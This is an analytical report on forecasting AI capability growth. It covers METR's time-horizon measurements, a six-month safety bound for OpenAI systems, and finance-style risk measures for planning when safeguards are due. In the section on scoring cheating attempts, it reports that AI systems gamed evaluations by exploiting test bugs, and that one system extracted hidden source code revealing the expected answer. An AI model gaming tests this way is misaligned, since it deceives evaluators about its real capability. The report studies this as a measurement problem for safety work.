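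An outcome with a 4% chance sometimes happens, so the model may have had the right form but unlucky parameter values. To explore this possibility, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not match the speed-up. Their median date for an AI researcher good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff was then February 2027. They also extended several simpler trends that do not rely on the full model, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They considered both different parameter values and changes to the model's structure as explanations for the miss, but could not reach a strong conclusion about which was responsible.

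## A six-month upper bound compared with what happened

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected how capable OpenAI's AI systems could become by April 2026, and based a safety judgement on that projection. It considered two dangers, a tenfold speed-up of AI research and AI systems that keep themselves running without people. METR concluded that six more months of development would pose little risk of either if trends held. April 2026 has passed, so the projection can now be compared with results.

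### Where the margin came from

METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It then resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a horizon for this system and a past growth rate for OpenAI's systems, and METR extended the horizon at that rate. It started each projection 60 days before the system's release, because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable system internally by then. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

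This is about five times the measured horizon. The horizon doubled every seven months on METR's long-run trend and every four months on its more recent one. The table applies both doubling times to the 6.8 months between late September 2025, where METR's lines began, and mid-April 2026. The calculation is rough and is not METR's.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
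|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (the estimate) | 5.3 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 5 h 50 min (top of the interval) | 11.4 hours | 18.9 hours |

Using the top of the starting interval more than doubles the result, while using the faster trend increases it by about two-thirds, so most of the margin in METR's bound probably came from uncertainty about how capable GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already was. Even the most extreme combination gives less than 20 hours, which fits METR's belief that most such calculations would give a bound below that. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information about its assumptions, and METR judged a 20-hour bound justified, but outsiders cannot check this.

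METR called the bound "within-model", meaning that it assumes the exponential curve is right and varies only the curve's parameters. In Kerkhof and colleagues' terms, METR used the narrow set of models and left out the wide one, so the bound covers only estimation error. It is also closer to a value at risk than to an expected shortfall, because it marks only where the worst 2.5% of cases begin.

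Adding smoothly accelerating curves would have made little difference over such a short period. If the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, the horizon after 6.8 months is 6% higher than with a constant doubling time. A sudden jump could raise the horizon much more, and METR explicitly excluded "trend-breaks" from algorithmic breakthroughs or unusually large increases in computing power.

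### OpenAI's systems up to April 2026

By the end of April, METR's measurement log included three newer OpenAI systems. Dan (2026), in *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News*, gives GPT-5.2 a horizon of 6.6 hours, with a 95% interval from 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes. Akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, gives 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a news summary by Smith gives about 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4. The first two figures predate METR's March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so they may be up to about an hour too high.

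All three estimates are less than half the bound. Accounting for the change of suite makes the comparison even more favourable to METR, because METR calculated the bound from its original suite but measured these systems on the enlarged one. If the bound rose by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did, it would be 20.8 hours.

But the log has no figure for GPT-5.5, which was probably the most capable OpenAI system released in the period. OpenAI (2026) updated its safety document for GPT-5.5 on April 24, and METR still listed it in May among the systems without a horizon. METR warns readers not to treat the log as a complete record of the most capable systems.

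The three low figures are also a weak test of the bound. METR noted that the errors in its measurements are highly correlated because they come mostly from the choice of tasks. If the tasks made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look weaker than it was, they probably made GPT-5.4 look weaker too, so later measurements would not reveal the error in the starting point that the bound makes a large allowance for. OpenAI's measured horizons would have had to double about every two months, from 2 hours 42 minutes in November, for a released system to measure above 13 hours 25 minutes by mid-April. Growth could have been nearly twice as fast as METR's recent trend without any published estimate exceeding the bound.

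Comparing with the middle of the projection is more informative. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, scaled up by 55%, is about 4.2 hours. From there, a seven-month doubling time would bring released systems to about 6.7 hours by mid-April, and a four-month doubling time would bring them to about 9.7. GPT-5.4's horizon of 5.7 hours is slightly below the lower figure, so OpenAI was not ahead of the trend on METR's standard scoring.

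### Counting attempts that cheat

The comparison depends heavily on how cheating is scored. METR's standard scoring counts an attempt as a failure if the AI system cheats by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this rule applied to 14 of 385 attempts and lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. For GPT-5.4, Smith reports a horizon of about 13 hours if such attempts count as successes, just short of the unadjusted bound.

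On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published results for GPT-5.6 Sol. These bear on the April bound because the 60-day shift would place an equally capable system inside OpenAI in late April. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public system METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
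|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Other test scores and the long-run trend led it to believe that the system was not far beyond its competitors. METR applied the first rule when it made the projection, so 11.3 hours is the fairest figure to compare with the bound, and it falls below the bound. But scoring cheating as failure can understate ability, because a system that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one. The choice of rule changed the result by half a doubling for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 1.2 doublings for GPT-5.4 and more than 4.5 doublings for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's bootstrap did not vary the rule, so the bound does not account for this uncertainty.

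### What the intervals allow

METR made the bound for OpenAI, so Anthropic's results cannot break it, but they show how a reader could go wrong by treating it as a limit on the whole industry. In February 2026, two months before the date of the bound, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its log and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which suggests that the new estimate was above 16 hours.

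The intervals around all these estimates are wide, so the table gives a rough chance that each system's true horizon exceeds the bound. The calculation treats the upper half of each 95% interval as half of a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. This is a simplification, because a bootstrap interval is not strictly a statement of probability.

| AI system | Estimate and interval | Chance above 13.4 hours | Chance above 20.8 hours |
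|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6 hours (3.3 to 17.5) | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 40% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 45% | 26% |

The OpenAI figures therefore do not show that the bound failed, but they are too incomplete and uncertain to show that it held. For Claude Opus 4.6, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the interval is wide enough that the system could be a year ahead of METR's trend. The top of the interval is about 2.5 doublings above the estimate, or ten months of growth at four months per doubling.

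METR had some warning that an outcome near its upper bound would be hard to measure. It had calculated the horizon of a hypothetical system that matched the best real result on each task. This came to only about 10 hours on the original suite, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

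### A forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for faster growth in her forecast of January 14, 2026. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later, after seeing the results for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

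If her January uncertainty was roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, she had given a horizon above 100 hours about a 1% chance. But the revision did not require extraordinary growth, since going from 12 hours in early February to 100 by the end of December takes a doubling every three and a half months.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public AI systems on METR's newer tasks. At that rate, the longest horizon would reach about 35 hours by the end of December. Taken at face value, that figure is well within Cotra's January range and far below her March guess.

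A horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks may not mean the same as 27 hours on the old ones. Newsroom America reported that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. If the new tasks are harder for their length, the same AI system gets a shorter horizon on them. A horizon of 35 hours on the new suite would correspond to 100 on the old one if each new task were as hard as an old task nearly three times as long. That difference is plausible, since it would be a shift of about two-thirds of a standard deviation by Moss's estimate of how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

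At the reported growth rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours in November implies about 4.4 hours in early February, when Claude Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours on METR's older suite. Harder tasks could explain the gap, and in that case Cotra's revision may have been right about the tasks she had in mind. But METR's combined corrections had lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to about five hours even on the old suite. If that figure is closer to the truth, she revised her forecast because of an overestimate. The calculation can't settle which explanation is right, because it assumes that growth was steady and that Opus 4.6 was on the trend.

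An evaluator could try to convert between suites by measuring the same AI systems on both. When METR did this in January 2026, the horizon rose for GPT-5 and fell for one version of GPT-4, so no single conversion factor worked for both. The old suite also no longer gives good measurements of the systems that matter most for a current forecast. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing any horizon from a suite with longer tasks alongside diagnostic plots of how human time relates to difficulty for AI systems. These plots would at least show whether the new tasks continue the old scale.

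In March, Cotra already doubted that METR could create enough tasks similar to its existing ones to measure horizons through the end of the year. Having two people attempt each of 20 tasks that take 100 hours would require 4,000 hours of skilled work. Suitable tasks may also be scarce, because METR wants tasks that do not split easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting months are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks. If she is right, there are few real tasks on which to test a forecast of several hundred hours.

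### Two results a year

Banks compare past forecasts with outcomes, which they call backtesting. A bank that calculates a loss limit every day learns by the evening whether its loss exceeded the limit, so it gets about 250 results a year. When METR published its bound, it had been making forward projections for only about eight months, and it gave this as a reason for caution. Six-month projections that do not overlap produce two results a year. A correct 97.5% bound should fail on average once in 40 tests, or once in 20 years at that rate.

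With so few tests, a bad bound can go undetected for a long time. Suppose a bound that should fail 2.5% of the time fails 20% of the time. It still has an 80% chance of passing any one test, compared with 97.5% for a correct bound, so a single pass is only weak evidence that a bound is correct. The bad bound's chance of passing every test falls below 5% only after 14 tests, which would take METR seven years and a bank less than three weeks. A failure is more informative, because it is eight times as likely under the bad bound as under the correct one.

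METR could start a new six-month projection every month, but the projections would overlap and share most of their errors, like the options sold a day apart in Kerkhof and colleagues' experiment. Projections for several developers would add less information than their number suggests, because a new training method can spread from one developer to the others. Shorter projections would give more results, but a horizon that doubles every four months grows by only a quarter of a doubling in one month, while METR's measurements have usually been uncertain by a full doubling in each direction. Testing the method on older AI systems avoids the wait, but METR chose its curve after seeing how those systems performed.

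A projection that excludes trend breaks is also hard to prove wrong. If an OpenAI system had reached 30 hours in April, METR could fairly have said that the trend had broken. Its earlier assessment of GPT-5 had a worse form of this problem because it covered only "incremental" development, which METR defined as an improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. Any larger improvement was therefore outside the assessment. METR recognised the circularity and switched to a fixed period of six months. It could similarly list in advance the events that would count as a trend break, such as an increase in computing power above a stated size, and accept any other miss as a failure. A bank's backtest is stricter still, since a loss above the limit counts against the model even on a day like the crash of October 1987.

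## Expected shortfall across rival growth curves

METR's six-month bound assumed a single growth curve and marked only where the worst 2.5% of cases begin. An evaluator can also average the worst cases and include several curves. This takes four steps: choose a loss, choose what share of cases counts as the worst, average those cases under each curve, and combine the curves. The example uses the dates when the curves in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reach a 125-year time horizon. Moss did not do these calculations, and the finance papers that supply the formulas do not discuss AI.

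### Too late and too early

Let D be the date by which a developer plans to have its safeguards ready, and T the date on which AI systems cross the threshold. If T comes first, the loss is D − T, the number of months without adequate safeguards. The largest losses come from the earliest crossings, so as long as the earliest 5% of crossing dates all fall before D,

average of the worst 5% of losses = D − average of the earliest 5% of crossing dates

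The evaluator can therefore work with crossing dates alone and leave the developer to choose D afterwards.

In the finance measure, low values are the danger for an option's buyer and high values for its seller. With dates in place of prices, the buyer's side is the danger of acting too late and the seller's side is the cost of acting too early, such as safeguards that sit unused or a product held back for no reason. If m is a curve's mean crossing date, L the average of its earliest 5% of dates and R the average of its latest 5%, then

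risk of acting too late = m − L

risk of acting too early = R − m

For Moss's quadratic curve these are roughly 18 and 29 months. *Measures of Model Risk in Continuous-time Finance Models* gives a reason to expect such a difference for options, whose prices cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. Similarly, a future crossing cannot come before today but may come arbitrarily late. The longer tail is more dangerous for an option seller, who can lose far more than the price received, but for safety the shorter tail is more dangerous. An evaluator should therefore not average the two sides into one figure, although that paper does so for estimation risk.

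The second step is to choose what share of outcomes counts as the worst. One way is to estimate how much worse it is to be a month late than a month early. If it is 19 times as bad, the planning date that minimizes expected loss is the one with a 5% chance of an earlier crossing, since 1/(1 + 19) is 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the chance should be 1%. This ratio only sets where the tail begins.

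Expected shortfall depends more on the choice of model when it covers a smaller share of the worst cases. Fritzsch and colleagues found that forecasts of it differed on average by 7.5% of the forecast for the worst 5% of cases and by 20% for the worst 0.1%. International banking rules use the worst 2.5%. The calculations here use the worst 5%, as the option-pricing work does.

### The tail under each curve

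Expected shortfall for a curve can be calculated by averaging the earliest 5% of crossing dates in its simulated futures. Moss's post gives only means and 95% intervals, but these are enough to approximate it. In a normal distribution, the earliest 5% average 2.06 standard deviations before the mean, and a 95% interval begins 1.96 standard deviations before it, so the tail average is slightly earlier than the start of the interval.

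| Curve | Mean crossing date | Interval begins | Average of earliest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 | May 2031 |
| Quadratic | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 | Jun 2028 |
| Power law | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 | Nov 2028 |

For each curve, the standard deviation is calculated from the distance between the mean and the start of the interval, because the intervals are longer on the late side. A lognormal distribution with the same skew gives tail averages within a month of these. A more unusual distribution could change the averages more. Barrieu and Scandolo note that if only the mean and standard deviation are known, the worst 5% can average as much as 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, about twice the normal figure.

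### Four ways to combine the curves

The simplest option is to publish the table and leave the curves separate. This requires no weights and shows that the tail averages are almost three years apart. But a developer needs one date to plan for, and picking one row from the table in effect gives that curve all the weight.

A second option is to take the worst curve:

earliest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

where each L is one curve's tail average. Wang and Ziegel (2018), in *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation*, call this Max-ES, with ES for expected shortfall. It also needs no explicit weights, but it ignores every curve except the earliest.

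The third is the tail of a weighted mixture. The evaluator gives each curve a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and pools all the simulated futures in those proportions. The tail begins at the date q for which

w₁P₁(T < q) + w₂P₂(T < q) + … + wₙPₙ(T < q) = 5%

where P₁ is the probability under the first curve, and so on. The result is the average of all the pooled crossing dates before q. This treats the weights as real probabilities that each curve is right.

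An evaluator can also average the worst few curves. With the tail averages in order from earliest to latest, the formula for the worst k curves is

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k) / k

Averaging over the k worst curves applies expected shortfall a second time, to the curves. This unweighted version treats those k curves as equally plausible and gives the others no weight. *Spectral risk measures and uncertainty* (2019) defines a weighted version, which averages over the worst share of the total weight instead of a fixed number of curves.

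The table gives results in months after January 2027. The mixture weights its curves equally, and the last row averages the tails of all the curves for comparison. The last column adds Moss's saturating curve, which almost never reaches the threshold.

| Method | Three curves | With saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst curve | 17.1 (Jun 2028) | 17.1 |
| Average of worst two | 19.6 (Sep 2028) | 19.6 |
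| Tail of the mixture | 20.4 (Sep 2028) | 21.7 (Nov 2028) |
| Average of all tails | 30.5 (Jul 2029) | no date |

The mixture's tail comes ten months earlier than the average of the three curves' tails, although both use equal weights. About three-quarters of the mixture's earliest 5% comes from the quadratic curve, about a quarter from the power law and almost nothing from the line. Averaging the tails instead gives a third of the weight to the line's earliest dates, around May 2031, which would not be early for the other curves. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, prove that a mixture's expected shortfall is never less severe than the weighted average of its components' expected shortfalls. An evaluator who believes the weights should use the mixture, because averaging the tails understates the risk.

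A mixture of curves can have a higher expected shortfall than any of the curves in it. Suppose that under curve A the developer has a 1% chance of being 50 months late and is otherwise on time, while under curve B the developer is always 10 months late. Expected shortfall at the 5% level is 10 months for each curve. In an equal mixture, the worst 5% consists of a 0.5% chance of 50 months and a 4.5% chance of 10, which averages 14. Wang and Ziegel define a stricter measure that takes the longest delay under any curve at each percentile and then averages these delays over the worst 5%, which gives 18 here. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (2022) similarly combines the models into one distribution more conservative than any of them before measuring the risk. The stricter measure changes nothing for Moss's curves, because the quadratic curve is the earliest at every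 point in the tail.

### A curve that never crosses

If the evaluator gives any weight to a future in which AI systems never cross the threshold, the mixture has no mean crossing date. The average of the earliest 5% of outcomes, or tail average, still exists if the total chance of a crossing is at least 5%. Putting a quarter of the weight on a curve that never crosses makes the tail average just over a month later. With half the weight on that curve, the tail average is 23.5 months after January 2027, only three months later than with no weight on it.

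Expected shortfall therefore suits this problem better than splitting the variance, which had to leave out the saturating curve. Under expected shortfall, someone who puts the chance of a plateau at about 50% has little reason to plan for a much later date.

Under the worst-curve method, including a plateau can never shorten the safety margin. Fadina and colleagues describe a property they call uncertainty aversion, under which adding a scenario can never lower the measured risk, and show that it leads to worst-case measures. They point out that a risk manager may reasonably want the measured risk to fall when the added scenario is a safe one. Evidence for a plateau should be able to shorten a safety margin at least a little, and the mixture allows this.

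### Choosing the weights

The mixture's obvious weakness is that the data cannot determine its weights, because Moss's curves fit about equally well. A mechanical rule would hide this problem. One common rule makes each weight proportional to e raised to the curve's predictive score. Applied to Moss's scores, it would give the best curve around 400 times the weight of the worst, or 20 times with the older AI systems included, although the gaps between the scores are too small to distinguish the curves.

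The weights have to come from judgement, but the tail depends on them less than the mean does:

| Weight on linear, quadratic and power law | Mean date | Average of earliest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 50%, 50% | Mar 2030 | Aug 2028 |
| One-third each | Dec 2030 | Sep 2028 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | May 2031 | Nov 2028 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | Apr 2032 | mid-2029 |

Between the first row and the third, the mean moves by 14 months and the tail average by less than three. Two people who disagree about whether growth is accelerating can therefore roughly agree on when safeguards should be ready, unless one of them is nearly certain that growth is not accelerating. This depends on the line giving a much later date than the other two curves. For the one-month horizon, the curves are closer together, so the line would contribute more to the tail.

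The evaluator should still publish the weights, preferably before calculating the date, and let readers substitute their own. Alternatively, the evaluator can accept a range of weights and plan for the worst result within it. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) proposes something similar for banks, with several sets of weights over the scenarios instead of one. If the evaluator accepts anything from zero to half the weight for the line, and splits the rest evenly between the other two curves, the date to plan for is August 2028.

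Some recent work in finance favours weighting the alternatives over taking the worst case. *Weighted Generalized Risk Measure and Risk Quadrangle* (2026) argues that weighting uses all the analysts' expertise, while the worst case may be too conservative. Righi and Targino (2026), in *Robust risk measures*, object that a worst-case measure treats every possible error in the model as equally catastrophic. They give alternatives near a reference case more weight than distant ones. In one of their simulations, the worst-case figure rose in proportion to the size of the set of alternatives, while their weighted average rose more slowly.

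Weighting growth curves by distance is risky because it favors those that resemble the curve the evaluator started with. If that curve is the straight line, the accelerating curves get little weight because their dates are so different. Righi and Targino's method also averages the separate risk figures, and in the example, averaging gave the latest date.

Regulators use both maximums and averages. Wang and Ziegel describe how the international rules for banks' market risk do this. A bank first takes a maximum, calculating expected shortfall for the most severe 12-month period in a record going back at least to 2007. It then averages two figures that make different assumptions about how far losses in different markets offset each other, with equal weights set by the regulator. An evaluator could similarly weight the worst curve's tail and the mixture's equally, which would give about August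 2028.

### Which curves to admit

A list of curves can also count the same idea twice. Suppose someone adds a second accelerating curve with the same crossing dates as the quadratic one. The average of the worst two becomes two and a half months earlier, because those two are now the quadratic curve and its duplicate. The mixture moves by about a month if the evaluator still gives every curve equal weight. The worst-curve method gives the same result as before.

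The quadratic and the power law are already similar, so equal weights give accelerating growth two-thirds of the weight only because Moss tried two versions of it. The remedy is to assign weights first to ideas, such as steady, accelerating or levelling growth, and then divide each idea's weight among its curves. With half the weight on steady growth and half on accelerating growth, the mixture's tail average is November 2028, as in the table above. Adding an exact copy of the quadratic then leaves the total weight on acceleration unchanged, but it still moves the tail average forward by almost a month unless the two copies share one curve's weight.

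Extreme curves cause more trouble. Someone can always propose a curve with an earlier date than any on the list, and a worst-case method would then have to use that date. Elices and Giménez (2018), in *Applying hedging strategies to estimate model risk and provision calculation*, make the same complaint about the gap between the highest and lowest prices from a set of models, which can keep widening as analysts add models. Fritzsch and colleagues measured average disagreement partly because the ratio of the highest forecast to the lowest cannot fall when models are added.

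A mixture limits the effect of an extreme curve only if that curve's weight is well below the worst share. For example, if one curve implies that AI systems are certain to cross the threshold in January 2028, giving it a weight of 1% moves the mixture's tail average from September to July 2028. A weight of 5% can look like harmless open-mindedness, but the curve then fills almost the entire tail, and the average becomes January 2028 whatever the other curves imply.

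An evaluator can use rules to decide which growth curves to include. Of the 180 models that Fritzsch and colleagues tested against past losses, an average of 121 passed the test for expected shortfall. They then used the model confidence set procedure, which repeatedly removes the worst performer until a statistical test detects no difference in performance among the remaining models. The resulting set is designed to contain the best model with a stated probability, and it stays large when the data are uninformative.

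For growth curves it would stay large. Moss's four curves would probably all survive, and there are few later outcomes to test them against. Such a rule can still exclude a curve that the data have contradicted, such as the single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, but it can't exclude every S-curve with a higher ceiling.

The evaluator therefore needs a rule that does not depend on fit, such as requiring a written reason why growth should follow a curve before anyone calculates its crossing date. "AI systems will speed up AI research" is a reason to admit an accelerating curve. The rule would exclude a curve chosen only for its alarming or reassuring date. It still leaves room for bias, because people can usually find a reason for a curve they like. Showing the result with and without each curve would let readers see which curves matter.

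### A margin in months

The tail average can serve as a reserve of time, much as banks hold a reserve of capital against model risk. Suppose a developer normally plans around the straight line, with its mean date of July 2032. Following Kerkhof and colleagues' split, but with the mixture in place of the worst model, the reserve has two parts:

estimation margin = line's mean date − line's tail average = 14 months

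specification margin = line's tail average − mixture's tail average = 32 months

The safeguards should then be ready by September 2028, 46 months before July 2032. If they take 18 months to build, work should start in March 2027. Planning around the line's mean date would put the start in January 2031.

Measured from the mixture's mean date of December 2030, the margin is only 27 months, but the safeguards are still due in September 2028. Because the margin depends on the developer's original plan and the due date does not, an evaluator who reports a margin should always give the date as well.

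Even with this margin, there is about a 2% chance of crossing the threshold before September 2028 if the curves and weights are right, and nearly 5% if the quadratic curve is correct. If the line is correct, the safeguards will be ready almost four years early. A developer can accept that more easily for research and planning, which are useful anyway, than for a halt to development. It could use the full margin for research and planning and a shorter one for disruptive restrictions.

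Elices and Giménez set a bank's reserve equal to an expected shortfall, and their criteria for a good reserve also apply well to margins on AI capability projections. The calculation should be transparent and simple enough for both the traders and the risk department to do. The reserve should change smoothly over time and shrink as the contract nears its end and uncertainty falls. A bank that replaces a poor model with a better one should be able to release part of the reserve. Similarly, a developer that pays for better evidence could be allowed a shorter margin if that evidence is reassuring.

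One new measurement should not shorten the margin too abruptly. The banking rules that Wang and Ziegel describe guard against this by requiring the larger of today's figure and 1.5 times its average over the past 60 days. An evaluator who updates a projection every few months could use the longer of the newest margin and the average of the last few.

The analogy fails when the reserve or margin turns out to be too small. A bank can then raise more capital, but a developer cannot go back and start work earlier, so it has to build the safeguards faster or slow down the AI systems.

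### Evidence that would shorten the margin

The mixture also shows which discoveries would matter most. The table starts with equal weights on the three curves. When a curve drops out, the table splits its weight equally among the remaining curves and assumes that their mean dates stay the same.

| What the evaluator learns | Safeguards due | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Sep 2028 | – |
| Each curve's range is half as wide | May 2029 | 8 months later |
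| The quadratic curve is wrong | Feb 2029 | 4 months later |
| Both accelerating curves are wrong | May 2031 | 32 months later |
| The line is wrong | Aug 2028 | 2 months earlier |

Ruling out only the quadratic curve helps less than halving the estimation error, because the power law has nearly the same early tail as the quadratic. Ruling out acceleration altogether helps far more than either. The four main ways of gathering evidence contribute unequally to these discoveries.

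Adding more tasks of the present lengths mainly reduces estimation error in today's horizons. That is valuable for judging a current AI system, but a twofold error in the starting horizon moves the line's crossing date by only about four months. More human timings would help in a similar way. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no valid human time for 29% of its tasks.

Testing on longer tasks reduces estimation error for the strongest systems. It can also reveal specification error in the measurement if difficulty stops rising steadily with the time a task takes humans, although Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks based on a straight line would miss the change. But no test will include tasks anywhere near 125 years long, so part of this uncertainty will remain.

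Measuring systems released on more dates is the most direct way to tell the growth curves apart. Moss's quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027 on average, ten months before the line does. At 4.3 months per doubling, the line should be about 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five, below the quadratic curve at that point. That gap is larger than METR's usual uncertainty about a single system, so a year of new systems could shift the weights considerably. Several systems released in the same month would help much less, because a bend in the curve only shows up over time.

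Data on causes might reveal a change before it appears in the horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that horizons and computing power both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments limited by computing power, and derive that

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

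with every growth rate measured on a logarithmic scale. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon. They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. They used the older seven-month doubling time, so the delays are more informative now than the dates.

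To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training methods stayed nearly the same. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope relating the logarithms of computing power and horizon explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The relationship flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not regard two families as decisive.

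Their theory also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more computing power, but the possibility that they could is the main reason to expect acceleration. A slowdown in computing power would therefore justify moving weight towards slower curves only as far as computing power, not research labour, limits progress. The most useful data would show how much faster algorithms improve when a company adds researchers, human or AI, but not chips. If they improve hardly any faster, the accelerating curves, which account for most of the 46-month margin, lose much of their support.

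## Why capability curves are not stationary

The margins and backtests described so far use past errors to estimate the size of future ones. A bank can do this, up to a point, because it works with returns instead of prices. The S&P 500 was several times higher in 2017 than in 1996, so prices from 1996 are a poor guide to later ones. Daily percentage changes, however, have kept roughly the same small average and a similar range. If returns are stationary, thousands of past days are samples from one process, so the bank can count how often losses exceeded a limit and expect about the same frequency next year.

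Differencing means replacing a series with its changes. *Measures of Model Risk in Continuous-time Finance Models* replaces two of its market variables, one of them the trading volume of the index, with their day-to-day changes after a statistical test shows that they are not stationary.

For time horizons, the equivalent of a financial return is the change in the logarithm of the horizon, or its growth rate in doublings per year. If that rate varied around a fixed average, an evaluator could treat it the way a bank treats returns.

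### The record of doubling times

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling time of about seven months for AI systems released since 2019. By July of that year, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that growth had possibly sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR changed its tasks and published doubling times for several starting dates, on both the old tasks and the new ones:

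| Tasks | Systems since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| New | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, growth is faster when the record starts later. A doubling time of 196 days means 1.9 doublings a year, and one of 89 days means 4.1.

The projected crossing date depends heavily on the doubling time. The highest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026 was 27 hours. Reaching one working month from there requires 2.6 doublings, which would take 17 months at 196 days per doubling and less than eight months at 89 days.

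The evidence for slow early growth is thin because only three of the systems in the trend, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, came out before 2023. On the old tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time was 162 to 223 days over the whole period and 129 to 211 days since 2023, so the intervals overlapped heavily. On the new tasks, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the whole-period interval from the old tasks. The case for a faster recent trend therefore became much stronger when METR changed its tasks.

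The November 2026 update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, compared with January's estimate of 89 days. The two figures are not comparable because the tasks had changed again, so the longer doubling time does not necessarily mean that growth had slowed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning systems. Systems without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year.

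The table shows the record score every six months and the change over each six-month period, which corresponds to a return in finance. The scores come from Epoch AI, and we calculated the changes. For the margins of error, we combined Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two systems, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Date | Record score | Change over six months | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
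| April 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
| October 2023 | 126.2 | 0 | – |
| April 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | ± 5.7 |
| October 2024 | 136.6 | 10.1 | ± 4.2 |
| April 2025 | 144.6 | 8.0 | ± 3.4 |
| October 2025 | 150.0 | 5.4 | ± 2.3 |
| April 2026 | 158.6 | 8.6 | ± 2.6 |

The last four half-year changes are all compatible with a constant gain of 7.4 points, so growth from April 2024 to April 2026 looks like a return with a stable average. The year before does not fit that average, because no model clearly beat GPT-4 until the spring of 2024. An analyst also has only four changes from which to judge stability, whereas a bank gets about 250 returns a year.

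### When the yardstick changes

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. These changes lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 57% and 35%, and raised those of GPT-5 by 55%, o3 by 29% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Lower estimates for old systems and higher ones for new systems make the trend steeper.

A comparison of two systems shows the effect. The later of the two GPT-4 versions came out in November 2023, and GPT-5 came out 21 months later. On the old tasks, the horizon grew from 8.5 to 138 minutes between them, doubling every 5.2 months. On the new tasks, it grew from 3.6 to 214 minutes, doubling every 3.6 months. Changing the tasks raised the measured growth rate by almost half, although neither system had changed.

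The trend since 2023 moved less than this, and the new doubling time of 131 days is within the old interval. METR warns that this offers little reassurance. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so the estimate should have moved less than the interval suggests.

The yardstick can also change gradually. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for the longest tasks are too short relative to those for the other tasks. The horizons of the strongest AI systems would then be underestimated, and true growth would be faster than measured.

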